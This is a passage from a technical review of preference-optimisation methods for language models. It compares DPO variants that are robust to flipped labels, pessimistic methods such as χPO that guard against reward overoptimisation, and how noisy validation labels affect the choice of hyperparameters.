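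| Method | UltraFeedback (21 settings) | HH-Golden (15) | Nectar (14) | ORPO-mix (7) | All 57 | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% | 41.2% |
| "rDPO" | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 55.5% | 36.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| γ-PO | 49.6% | 51.2% | 48.7% | 48.9% | 49.7% | 42.5% |
| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% | 36.5% |
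| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% | 12.7% |

In the second row, it isn't clear whether the "rDPO" baseline is Chowdhury and colleagues' robust loss or a correction for DPO's bias towards length, because the paper cites work on the length correction instead of the robust loss.

This comparison comes from the PLC-DPO paper. The paper tried three presets for its own method on the evaluation sets and used the most aggressive one throughout, while the other methods kept settings based on their original papers. Tuning can't explain all of the advantage, because PLC-DPO also beat DPO in all 24 variations of a separate test, with win rates from 53% to 64%.

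The low β of 0.01 probably matters more, because it keeps margins so small that Dr. DPO hardly differs from DPO. PLC-DPO divides by the standard deviation and ROPO sorts the pairs, so neither depends on the size of the margins. They were also the only two methods that clearly outperformed DPO on UltraFeedback.

The judge may also favour PLC-DPO. Cho and colleagues used one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, both to pick the winners and to check whether the labels PLC-DPO suspected of being flipped really were. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, the win rate against DPO was 56.75% for PLC-DPO and 56.5% for ROPO. On the 80 Vicuna prompts, it was 61% for PLC-DPO and 55% for ROPO.

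Correcting for wrong labels can hurt performance when few labels are wrong. On Nectar without added flips, ROPO won only 26% of comparisons with DPO, averaged over three benchmarks, but it won 69% when 30% of labels were flipped. ROPO's fixed rule of discarding a fifth of the data seems to hurt when most labels are right. PLC-DPO won 50% of comparisons with DPO without added flips and 72% with them.

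### Human disagreement

Cho and colleagues tested whether the tied state responds to real ambiguity by using a trained PLC-DPO policy to score 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset with several human labels per pair. The average weight on "tied" was 8.1% when the annotators were unanimous, 9.0% when they were split and 10.0% when most chose a tie.

The order is right and the differences are too large to be due to chance, but the effect on training would be slight. Even where most people saw a tie, about 90% of the weight went to "clean" or "flipped". The same happened with pairs of equally rated responses that the researchers had added to UltraFeedback. The flipped weight averaged 19% on these pairs and 13% on the others, while the tied weight averaged 9% and 8%. PLC-DPO thus mostly treats disagreement as a sign of a labelling error, which is a poor way to handle a minority view.

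### A policy that judges its own labels

Hölder-DPO, ROPO and PLC-DPO all use a low policy margin as evidence that a label is wrong. The margin is also low for correct labels from which the policy could learn something new, so these methods may discard or reverse the labels that are most useful for training.

How often this happens depends on how accurate the policy is, as with Dr. DPO's weights. The experiments with known flips give some direct evidence. PLC-DPO has no list of flagged pairs, so the table shows what share of its total weight on "flipped" fell on pairs that really had been flipped.

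| Test | Injected flips among suspects | If suspects were picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hölder-DPO, IMDB, 40% random flips | 64–93%, depending on γ | 40% |
| ROPO, TL;DR, highest-loss 20% of pairs | 60% | the flip rate |
| DPO, same test | 34% | the flip rate |
| PLC-DPO, UltraFeedback, 20% random flips | 38% | 20% |
| PLC-DPO, 30% "hard-pair" flips | 35% | 30% |
| PLC-DPO, 5% "hard-pair" flips | 1% | 5% |

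Some of the remaining flagged labels were natural errors, which were counted as the method's mistakes even though it was right to flag them. This matters least for IMDB, where a classifier set the true ranking and the researchers had removed pairs that were nearly tied. Even there, between 7% and 36% of the flagged labels were right. In the ROPO test, up to 8% of the whole dataset was discarded even though its labels hadn't been flipped. This filtering would lower a flip rate of 20% to 10%, but a rate of 40% only to 35%.

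There is some evidence that the other labels PLC-DPO treated as flipped on UltraFeedback were wrong. Skywork's reward model disagreed with 23% of the original labels on a held-out sample. When a label it disagreed with was compared with one it agreed with, PLC-DPO gave the first a higher flipped weight 78% of the time. But two models can agree because they share a bias, so this result can't replace human checks.

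The "hard-pair" tests are the most worrying, and the only ones here in which the flips don't appear to be random. Cho and colleagues don't define "hard-pair". At a 5% flip rate, PLC-DPO gave the injected errors an average flipped weight of 7%, compared with 28% for unaltered pairs. A randomly chosen error outranked a randomly chosen unaltered pair only 29% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This figure rose to 37% at a 10% flip rate, 49% at 20% and 59% at 30%. With random flips at a 20% rate, it was 73%.

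The most likely explanation is that the policy ranked these responses the same way as the wrong labels, either from the start or because it had learnt to from the data. Correction then keeps the wrong labels and reverses some of the correct ones that contradict them. A consistent human bias could have the same effect, as it could with Dr. DPO. Lengthening PLC-DPO's warm-up doesn't address this. When Cho and colleagues extended it from 7% to 30% of training, detection of random flips hardly changed, and more warm-up would only strengthen a bias that the policy shares with the annotators.

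### Evidence from trusted pairs

Meta-reweighting avoids this circle by using a small set of pairs whose labels the developer trusts. It asks whether training on a pair would improve the policy on the trusted set. If $g_i$ is the gradient from training pair $i$ and $g_{\text{trusted}}$ the average gradient on the trusted pairs, a small step of size $s$ on pair $i$ changes the trusted loss by about

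$$-s\; g_{\text{trusted}} \cdot g_i.$$

The method raises a pair's weight when its gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient from trusted pairs, and lowers it, usually with a floor of zero, when the two point in opposite directions. Flipping a label reverses the direction of a DPO gradient, so a flipped pair that resembles the trusted ones loses its weight. A surprising but correct pair keeps its weight, because the test doesn't depend on whether the policy already ranks the two responses as the label does.

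This works only if the trusted labels are free of the bias that affects the rest and cover the same kinds of prompt. If a topic makes up 1% of the data, a random trusted set of 200 pairs has a 13% chance of containing no example of it. The weights on that topic would then depend on how the policy generalises from other topics. Each update also needs extra gradient calculations, which take a lot of compute for a large model, whereas PLC-DPO took no longer to train than DPO.

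## How can training avoid favouring responses that the data do not cover?

Even correct labels describe only the responses that annotators compared. Training also changes the probabilities of all other responses, and the learned reward for those is an extrapolation. Overoptimisation is the loss of true quality that occurs when training favours responses whose learned reward is too high.

Errors in the learned reward do harm even if it is too low as often as it is too high, because training pushes the policy towards the responses that the reward overrates. Suppose many ratings show that one response succeeds 60% of the time. Ten others succeed only 30% of the time, but each has a single rating. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten was rated a success. Its average is then 100%, so a learner that compares averages will prefer it to the better response.

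Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation. They distinguish it from intrinsic uncertainty, which arises when the data contain too little information about the best response. No method can remove intrinsic uncertainty, but a learner can avoid spurious correlation by subtracting from each estimate a penalty at least as large as that estimate's likely error.

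Pessimism means scoring a response lower the less the data cover it. Online learning algorithms often do the opposite and add a bonus to options they have little data on, so that they try those options. Jin and colleagues point out that the pessimistic penalty is this exploration bonus with its sign reversed.

### Single-policy and all-policy coverage

Coverage measures how much probability the data-collecting model gave to the responses that a policy would produce. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the data. They measure a policy's coverage by the coefficient

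$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

averaged over prompts. A higher value means worse coverage. The reference model itself scores 1. In the two-response example, where the reference model gives the responses probabilities of 90% and 10%, a policy that always gives the first response scores 1.1 and one that always gives the second scores 10.

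The coefficient limits how far errors in the learned reward can grow when the policy moves. Let $e(y)$ be the error for response $y$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,|e(y)| \;\le\; \sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\sqrt{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e(y)^2}.$$

If the typical error on the reference model's responses is 0.1, the average error can reach 0.32 for a policy with a coefficient of 10. Preference data reveal only differences in reward, so Huang and colleagues apply the inequality to errors in those differences.

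All-policy coverage means that the coefficient is small for every policy that training could produce. Single-policy coverage requires a small coefficient for only one good policy, so the data can leave bad responses almost unexplored. A method whose guarantee needs only single-policy coverage will do nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover. DPO's guarantee and rDPO's error bound both depend on all-policy coverage.

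Coverage is harder to achieve for long responses. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show how the ratios between two policies' probabilities multiply across steps. In a language model, each token is a step. If a policy makes every token of a 100-token response 10% more likely than the reference model does, the whole response becomes nearly 14,000 times more likely.

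### How χPO changes the penalty

The KL divergence grows too slowly to keep the policy within the covered region. For a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of one in a million, the KL divergence is only 13.8. Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the χ² divergence (chi-squared), which for the same policy is about 500,000:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2 = \frac{C(\pi)-1}{2}.$$

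The penalty therefore rises in step with the coefficient that limits the reward error. Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Let $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The derivative of the KL term with respect to $\pi(y \mid x)$ is log z + 1, and that of the χ² term is z − 1. At the best policy the reward must balance the two, apart from a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt:

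$$r(x,y) = \beta\,(z + \log z) + \text{constant}.$$

DPO has log z where χPO has z + log z, and the constant again cancels between two responses. The χPO loss is thus −log σ(m), with the new margin

$$m = \beta\,(z_w + \log z_w) - \beta\,(z_l + \log z_l).$$

The χ² penalty alone would not allow this step, because the optimal policy can then give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the equation for the reward fails for those responses. The KL term prevents this, and Huang and colleagues' guarantee holds even if the KL term has a very small weight.

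The new term limits how much more likely any response can become. Probabilities add up to one, so at least one response must have z ≤ 1 and therefore z + log z ≤ 1. If rewards span a range of R, no response can have z + log z above 1 + R/β, so z can be at most 1 + R/β. DPO's limit is $e^{R/\beta}$. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, χPO can multiply a response's probability by at most 11, and DPO by up to about 22,000.

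χPO also clips the margin to between −2R and 2R. Beyond those limits the pair stops affecting the policy, so a single label no longer has an infinite target. One side effect of the new link is that χPO's initial updates are twice as large as DPO's at the same β. For small changes in probability, χPO behaves like DPO with β doubled, so a comparison at equal β is not quite like for like.

### Bias against overoptimisation

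Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's true expected reward and $s$ for the typical error of the learned reward differences on the reference model's responses. Huang and colleagues prove that the policy $\hat\pi$ learned by χPO satisfies, with high probability and up to constant factors,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; s\sqrt{C(\pi^*)} \;+\; \beta\, C(\pi^*) \;+\; \frac{s^2}{\beta}$$

for every comparison policy $\pi^*$. The term βC(π*) is bias. It grows with β because the penalty holds the policy back even where a move would help. The term s²/β is the overoptimisation error, which shrinks as β grows.

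Training can overestimate the learned policy's reward by about $s\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}$, where $C(\hat\pi)$ is the policy's coverage coefficient, while the penalty subtracts about $\beta\,C(\hat\pi)$. The overestimate therefore exceeds the penalty by at most $s^2/(4\beta)$, however far the policy moves. A KL penalty gives no such limit, because the coverage coefficient can grow exponentially with the KL divergence.

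If $s$ is 0.1 and the comparison policy's coefficient is 2, β = 0.01 gives a bias of 0.02 and an overoptimisation error of 1. At β = 0.5 the two numbers change places, with a bias of 1 and an overoptimisation error of 0.02. They are equal, at 0.14, when

$$\beta = \frac{s}{\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}} \approx 0.07.$$

At this value of β, the bound is proportional to $s\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ pairs. But β is hard to set this way because a developer doesn't know $C(\pi^*)$. If the developer sets β using only $s$, the error grows with $C(\pi^*)$ instead of its square root.

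The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a model that can represent the ideal policy for the new penalty. The bound on $s$ contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is about 7 for a reward range of 1 and about 22,000 for a range of 5, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales than for estimating how much data a developer needs. Who wrote the responses also matters, because in Golden HH, where GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers, staying close to the reference model does not guarantee staying close to the data.

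### The four-response example

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four possible responses. A safe response has a true reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 50%. Two rare responses, A and B, have true rewards of 1 and 0, and each has a reference probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of pairs in the data. A common bad response has a true reward of 0 and the remaining reference probability.

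The model can represent only two reward functions, the correct one and one that swaps the rewards of A and B. If neither rare response appears in the data, both functions fit equally well and training may choose the wrong one. With ten pairs, both responses are missing 12% of the time.

For $n$ = 10 and β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward. The safe response gets a weight of 0.5 × e⁵ ≈ 74 and response B a weight of 0.05 × e¹⁰ ≈ 1,101. The other two weights total 0.45. Response B therefore gets 1,101/1,176, or 93.7%, of the probability.

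For χPO, z + log z must be 10 higher for B than for a response with a learned reward of 0, and 5 higher for the safe response. The probabilities must also add up to one. These conditions give z ≈ 5.17 for B, 1.45 for the safe response and 0.04 for the other two.

| | Safe response | Rare response B (overrated) | Rare response A (truly best) | Common bad response | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
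| Reference model | 50% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6.3% | 93.7% | under 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72.3% | 25.9% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.36 |

DPO loses nearly all the true reward, while χPO still improves on the reference model. DPO also lowers the probability of every response in the data, including the safe one, which annotators usually preferred. Several research groups have seen DPO reduce the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this kind of extrapolation can cause it.

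The result depends on training having chosen the wrong reward function. If it had chosen the correct one, DPO would have earned 0.97 and χPO only 0.62. If training is equally likely to choose either function, DPO earns 0.50 on average and χPO 0.49. Pessimism therefore protects against the worst case here but doesn't improve the average. It would improve the average in the earlier example of ten responses with one rating each, because there the learner favours overrated responses.

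A larger β also helps DPO to some extent. In this example, DPO's true reward peaks at 0.34 with β at about 0.55, while χPO's peaks at 0.37 with β at about 0.15. With $n$ = 1,000 and the best β for each, DPO falls short of the safe response's reward of 0.5 by 0.03 and χPO by 0.003.

To rule out this remedy, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which the safe response is only slightly better than the rest. Suppose its advantage is 1/ln n. To avoid overoptimisation on the original prompt, DPO needs a β of at least about 1/(2 ln n), which gives the safe response on the second prompt a probability of at most 88%. DPO's shortfall therefore shrinks only like 1/log n, so it halves as n grows from 100 pairs to 10,000. At χPO's $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate, it would fall to a tenth.

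### Results on TL;DR summaries

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives the mean win rate over three training runs and its standard error.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% ± 2.1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% ± 0.8 | 56.1% ± 0.6 |
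| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% ± 0.7 | 48.0% ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% ± 3.9 | 50.6% ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% ± 1.5 | 52.8% ± 2.3 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% ± 0.2 | 51.6% ± 0.8 |

DPO and χPO perform about equally well at β = 0.05 with one pass over the data, a standard setting for DPO. χPO does better when training runs longer or β is lower, where overoptimisation should be worst. At β = 0.005, DPO's win rate drops to 14.7% after one pass and continues to fall with further training, while χPO's stays above 50%. χPO's policy also has a much lower KL divergence from the reference model at the same β.

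For small changes, χPO acts like DPO with β doubled, but this can't explain a gap of 36 points, since it would only make χPO at β = 0.005 resemble DPO at 0.01. However, the experiment used few settings and did not add flipped labels. On this evidence, a developer who already knows a good β and stops after one pass would gain little from χPO. The win rates after four passes also don't fully fit the theory, because χPO did slightly worse with the stronger penalty.

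### DPO with a supervised loss

Another way to keep the policy on covered responses is to train it on them directly. Zhihan Liu, Shicong Cen and Adam Fisch, each with colleagues, proposed versions of this idea in 2024. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;-\; \lambda\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where λ sets the strength of the added term. That term is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning, and it rewards the policy for keeping the reference model's responses likely. Cen and colleagues' method, value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), also has an online form that reverses the sign of this term.

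The loss can be justified by a worst-case game in which the learner first chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses the most damaging reward function that still fits the labels well. Liu and colleagues proved that the best policy in this game needs only single-policy coverage. Solving the game is impractical for a language model, so they let the adversary choose first. The learner's best reply then has DPO's closed form, and the problem reduces to the loss above.

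Changing the order is harmless if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two members. The set of linear reward functions is convex, but the set of functions that a neural network of a fixed size can represent is not always convex, because the average of two such functions may require a larger network.

In the four-response example, the supervised term can't distinguish the two reward functions when neither rare response is in the data. This is because the two policies swap the probabilities of the rare responses, and the reference model gives both the same probability. Training may again choose the policy that favours response B, however strong the supervised term is.

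If the model could also represent the average of the two functions, A and B would each have a learned reward of 0.5. Training with the supervised term would select this average because its policy stays closest to the reference model's responses. At β = 0.1, that policy gives the safe response a probability of 83% and each rare response 8.3%, for a true reward of 0.50. A learner that chose its policy before the adversary chose a reward function would reach the same probabilities, even with only two reward functions available.

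Huang and colleagues' two-prompt counterexample shows that the guarantee can fail without convexity. But it depends on a model that can represent only two reward functions and on a tie being broken the wrong way. A large network is much more flexible, even if its reward functions don't form a convex set. The TL;DR experiment didn't include the supervised loss, so it doesn't show whether χPO works better in practice.

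### Worst-case rewards

Fisch and colleagues also use reward models more directly, in a method called reward distillation. The policy learns to match the differences in reward that a separate reward model assigns to responses, rather than fitting yes-or-no labels. These targets are finite, which avoids DPO's push towards infinite margins. The pessimistic version trains the policy to do well under the least favourable reward model in a family.

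In the four-response example, a family containing both reward functions would give the 83% policy. The protection depends on the reward models giving different scores where there is little data. If every model in the family scored response B too highly, the worst case would still favour it.

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, give each response its own margin of error, κ. The worst-case reward is the estimate minus κ, so the best policy is DPO's policy multiplied by a penalty and rescaled:

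$$\pi_{\text{robust}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)\; e^{-\kappa(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This adjustment can be applied to a finished DPO model without retraining it. In the four-response example with β = 0.1, response B loses its lead if its penalty exceeds the safe response's by only 0.27. If B's penalty is larger by 1, the full range of the reward, and A's is at least as large as the safe response's, the safe response gets over 99% of the probability.

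To calculate κ, Ahmed and colleagues treat the responses to a prompt as points in a network and the comparisons as links between them. A response with few or indirect links gets a large κ. If annotators have compared responses P and Q 100 times, but Q and S only once, the penalty for S is about twice that for P. If the comparisons connect all the responses, then with high probability the true rewards lie within the resulting margins of error.

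Language-model data rarely meet that condition, because a typical prompt has only one pair of responses and the policy can produce countless others. Ahmed and colleagues tested the full method in a gridworld, a small simulated environment where some actions are risky and some are rarely compared. The method raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and reduced constraint violations by 73%.

In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen language model trained on HH, they replaced κ with an ambiguity score based on the margin. Preference accuracy stayed at 58% (confidence interval 48% to about 67%). The gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses rose from 22.0 to 23.1 at the stronger setting. A wider gap means a more confident policy, which one would not expect from pessimism. A score that is the same for every response to a prompt would also cancel when the probabilities are rescaled,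 so the method needs a way to score individual responses.

### The case against pessimism as a general rule

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether offline learners should always be pessimistic. They study a bandit problem with a fixed record of past pulls, in which the learner must choose one machine. Their rules score each machine by

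$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is its average payout so far and $n_i$ is its number of pulls. A negative $c$ is pessimistic, a positive $c$ is optimistic, and zero simply trusts the averages.

Suppose machine A has paid 6 times in 10 pulls and machine B has paid on its only pull. With $c = -1$, A scores 0.28 and B scores 0, so the learner chooses A. With $c = 0$ or $c = 1$, it chooses B.

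Xiao and colleagues prove that all three kinds of rule have nearly the same worst-case loss. For any suitable $c$, positive or negative, the loss is at most of the order of $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of pulls of the least-tried machine. No rule can do much better on the worst problem. They also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. A rule that does as well as possible on one problem can lose arbitrarily more than necessary on another.

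Whether pessimism or optimism works better depends on which machines the data cover. Pessimism works well if the frequently tried machines include a good one, while optimism works well if the data are enough to identify all the bad machines and the good ones remain nearly untried. In simulations with 100 machines, each approach performed best in the conditions that suited it.

Conditions that suit pessimism are more common when there are many options. If the data cover a random half of ten machines, the pessimistic rule has a better error bound than the optimistic one in at least 99.6% of cases. With two machines and one of them covered, the figure is at least 50%. Pessimism also has an advantage if one judges a rule relative to how hard it is to estimate the best machine's value. Let $b_i$ be a margin of error that holds for every machine. A learner that picks the machine $j$ with the highest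 $\hat\mu_j - b_j$ gets

$$\mu_j \;\ge\; \hat\mu_j - b_j \;\ge\; \hat\mu_* - b_* \;\ge\; \mu_* - 2b_*,$$

where the star marks the best machine. The loss is at most twice the margin of error for the best machine, however little the data say about the others. This is the bandit form of a single-policy guarantee.

Pessimism is usually a sensible default because a language model has an enormous number of possible responses and a carefully fine-tuned reference model produces many good ones. It is a poor choice when the reference model is bad. Chehbouni and colleagues found that most of the preferred responses they checked in the harmless portion of HH were unacceptable. A pessimistic method would keep the policy close to responses like those, although the better answers probably lie elsewhere. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, worse reference models needed a smaller β, which also suggests that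 pessimism works less well when the reference model is bad.

### Flipped labels and poor coverage together

Pessimism alone gives limited protection against a flipped label. In the two-response example with a flipped label and β = 0.1, χPO gives the worse response 72% of the probability, whereas DPO gave it nearly all. The true expected reward with χPO is 0.28, still far below the reference model's 0.90.

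Coverage also determines how much harm label errors do. They increase the error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses, and moving the policy away from the reference model can multiply that error by up to $\sqrt{C(\pi)}$. The same share of wrong labels can therefore do about three times as much harm to a policy with a coefficient of 20 as to one with a coefficient of 2.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) deals with both problems in stages. An attacker may alter a share α of the pairs in any way, changing responses as well as labels. The method fits a reward model to the 1 − α share of pairs that the model fits best, refitting and reselecting until the fit stops improving. This selection is optimistic in the sense used earlier for robust objectives. The method then builds a set of plausible rewards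 around the fitted model and chooses a policy pessimistically over that set.

The guarantee depends on coverage. Under uniform coverage, the pairs vary in every direction that the reward could depend on. Two weaker conditions give error bounds that grow as $\alpha^{1/4}$ and $\sqrt{\alpha}$. The table shows these factors but omits others that multiply them, such as the number of features and decision steps, so it is best read down each column.

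| Share corrupted (α) | Uniform coverage | Generalised coverage ratio, $\sqrt{\alpha}$ | Relative condition number, $\alpha^{1/4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The benefit of uniform coverage is large only when very few pairs are corrupt. The results also require a known α and rewards that are linear in fixed features, so they don't apply directly to training a whole language model.

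*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends χPO to noisy labels without assuming linear rewards. It keeps χPO's margin $m$ but replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared error in probability, $(1-\sigma(m))^2$. This loss never exceeds 1, so one badly fitted label can't dominate training. With DPO's margin instead, it would be the loss that Hölder-DPO's code uses at γ = 1.

They allow for two kinds of noise. Labels may flip at random at a known rate ε, which the method corrects by dividing the label by 1 − 2ε after coding it as 1 or −1. A share α of labels may also come from an arbitrary source. If the arbitrary errors occur before the random flips, the bound is

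$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; e^{2R}\,\frac{V}{R}\,\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}\left(\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\alpha}\right),$$

where $V$ limits the implicit reward differences, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. It depends only on the coverage of the comparison policy. More data removes the effect of known random flips, at the same cost of 1/(1 − 2ε) as in rDPO, but the error from arbitrary corruption remains. The β that balances bias against overoptimisation also rises with α, so this theory supports a larger β for corrupt labels.

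The guarantee is still weak. With R = 1, V = 2 and a coefficient of 2, the factor in front of the brackets is about 21. At α = 1%, the corruption term is 2.1, more than the whole range of the reward. Zhou and colleagues believe a better proof could replace $\sqrt{\alpha}$ with α, which would reduce the term to 0.2.

Under a privacy scheme called randomised response, a developer flips some labels at random, at a known rate, so that nobody can be sure what an annotator chose. If corruption happens after these flips, the last term in the brackets becomes $\sqrt{\alpha/(1-2\varepsilon)}$, because correcting for the flips also magnifies the effect of the corrupted labels. A flip rate of 38% doubles this term.

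*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) covers both RLHF and DPO. It finds that the order matters for linear models too, and that the same order is harder.

All these bounds assume that each response has a single reward. If preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, none of the three is best. The usual goal is then a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage isn't enough to find one, however much data there is, because the learner also needs data on the responses that could beat that policy.

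Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study a similar problem with several agents, each with its own preferences. They assume that the data cover a stable outcome and every change a single agent could make to it. The error of their method is then proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$, but the algorithm that finds such an outcome takes too long to run. A faster algorithm achieves the same rate for a weaker kind of stability.

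Few experiments have tested flipped labels and poor coverage together. Zhou and colleagues ran a small test of SquareχPO with GPT-2-large and 1,697 financial questions. GPT-4o wrote a cautious and a risky answer to each question. The researchers used a privacy flip rate of 38% and a corruption rate of 10%, and measured how often each trained model beat the fine-tuned starting model.

| Order of errors | Labels flipped in total | χPO | SquareχPO |
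|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption, then privacy flips | 40% | 64.2% | 67.0% |
| Privacy flips, then corruption | 44% | 59.8% | 60.0% |

The squared loss helped slightly in one setting and hardly at all in the other. The lower win rates in the second row may be due to the larger number of flipped labels, which results from how the test applied the errors. With about 170 test questions, a three-point difference could also be due to chance. Because GPT-4o wrote all the answers and the test didn't vary coverage, we can't tell from these results how well the method handles both problems at once.

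## How are the parameters chosen when the validation labels are also wrong?

Every method so far requires the developer to choose at least one number, such as β, an assumed flip rate ε or Dr. DPO's β′. Developers usually train several models and compare them on held-out preference pairs. But those pairs normally come from the same annotators as the training data and contain the same kinds of error.

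### What random flips do to a validation score

Suppose a policy ranks a share $a$ of the held-out pairs correctly, and random errors flip a share ε of their labels. The policy agrees with a recorded label if both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\,(1-a) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

At ε = 0.3, true accuracies of 66% and 64% measure as 56.4% and 55.6%. The better policy still leads on average, but its lead shrinks from 2 points to 0.8, so random error can hide it more easily. Label flips don't change how often the two policies disagree, so the random error in the measured lead stays about the same. Detecting the lead therefore takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, or about six times as many here. If the two policies disagree on 10% of pairs, 1,000 clean pairs put the lead two standard errors above zero. The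 same test needs 6,250 pairs at ε = 0.3 and 25,000 at ε = 0.4.

Noisy labels can reverse which of two models has the lower validation loss. Take a judgement with a true reward gap of 1 and 20% of its labels flipped. A policy with the correct margin of 1 has a DPO loss of 0.58 on clean labels and 0.67 on the noisy ones. A policy that has learnt the smaller gap implied by the noisy labels, 0.57, has losses of 0.60 and 0.65, so it does better on the noisy labels despite doing worse on the clean ones. A developer who knew the flip rate ε could apply rDPO's correction to the validation loss, but ε is often the parameter they are trying to choose.

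Accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so it avoids this problem but is a poor guide to choosing β and ε. With many labels per judgement, DPO, cDPO and rDPO learn different margins but the same ranking, for any assumed ε below one half. In the two-response example with an estimated reward gap of 1, the best policies at β = 1 and β = 0.1 both count as ranking the second response higher, but the policy at β = 1 produces it 23% of the time and the policy at β = 0.1 over 99.9% of the time.

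### Errors with a pattern

Systematic label errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs. Policy A ranks 70% of pairs correctly, whether the longer or the shorter response is better. Policy B favours longer responses, so it is right 90% of the time when the longer response is better and 30% of the time when the shorter one is. Annotators also favour longer responses and mislabel half of the pairs where the shorter one is better, which makes 20% of all labels wrong.

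| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 66% |
| Measured accuracy if the 20% of errors were random | 62% | 59.6% |
| Measured accuracy if the errors favour longer responses | 62% | 74% |

More validation pairs would only make the wrong choice look more certain.

The way developers build a dataset can introduce such patterns without any annotator. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied datasets in which a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller one writes every rejected response. Suppose some feature of style, such as bullet points, appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's responses and $p_r$ of the smaller model's. A classifier that looks only at this feature then matches the label in a share

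$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

of pairs. With bullet points in 80% and 30% of responses, that is 75%, and collecting more pairs doesn't lower it. The feature can also look harmless overall. If bullet points are 40 points more common in chosen responses about cooking and 40 points less common in those about mathematics, they predict nothing across an equal mix of the two. Within each topic, though, they match 70% of the labels.

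Policies trained on pairs of responses from two models had higher accuracy on those pairs but did worse on outside tests. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points, averaged over four benchmarks, when trained on a dataset with many generating models and an AI judge. It lost 0.1 points on average when pairs of models supplied the responses. Held-out pairs from the same two generators would share the shortcut, so they couldn't reveal the problem. Curci and colleagues instead used separate benchmarks to choose β and the learning rate.

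### Why a better ranking may not mean better text

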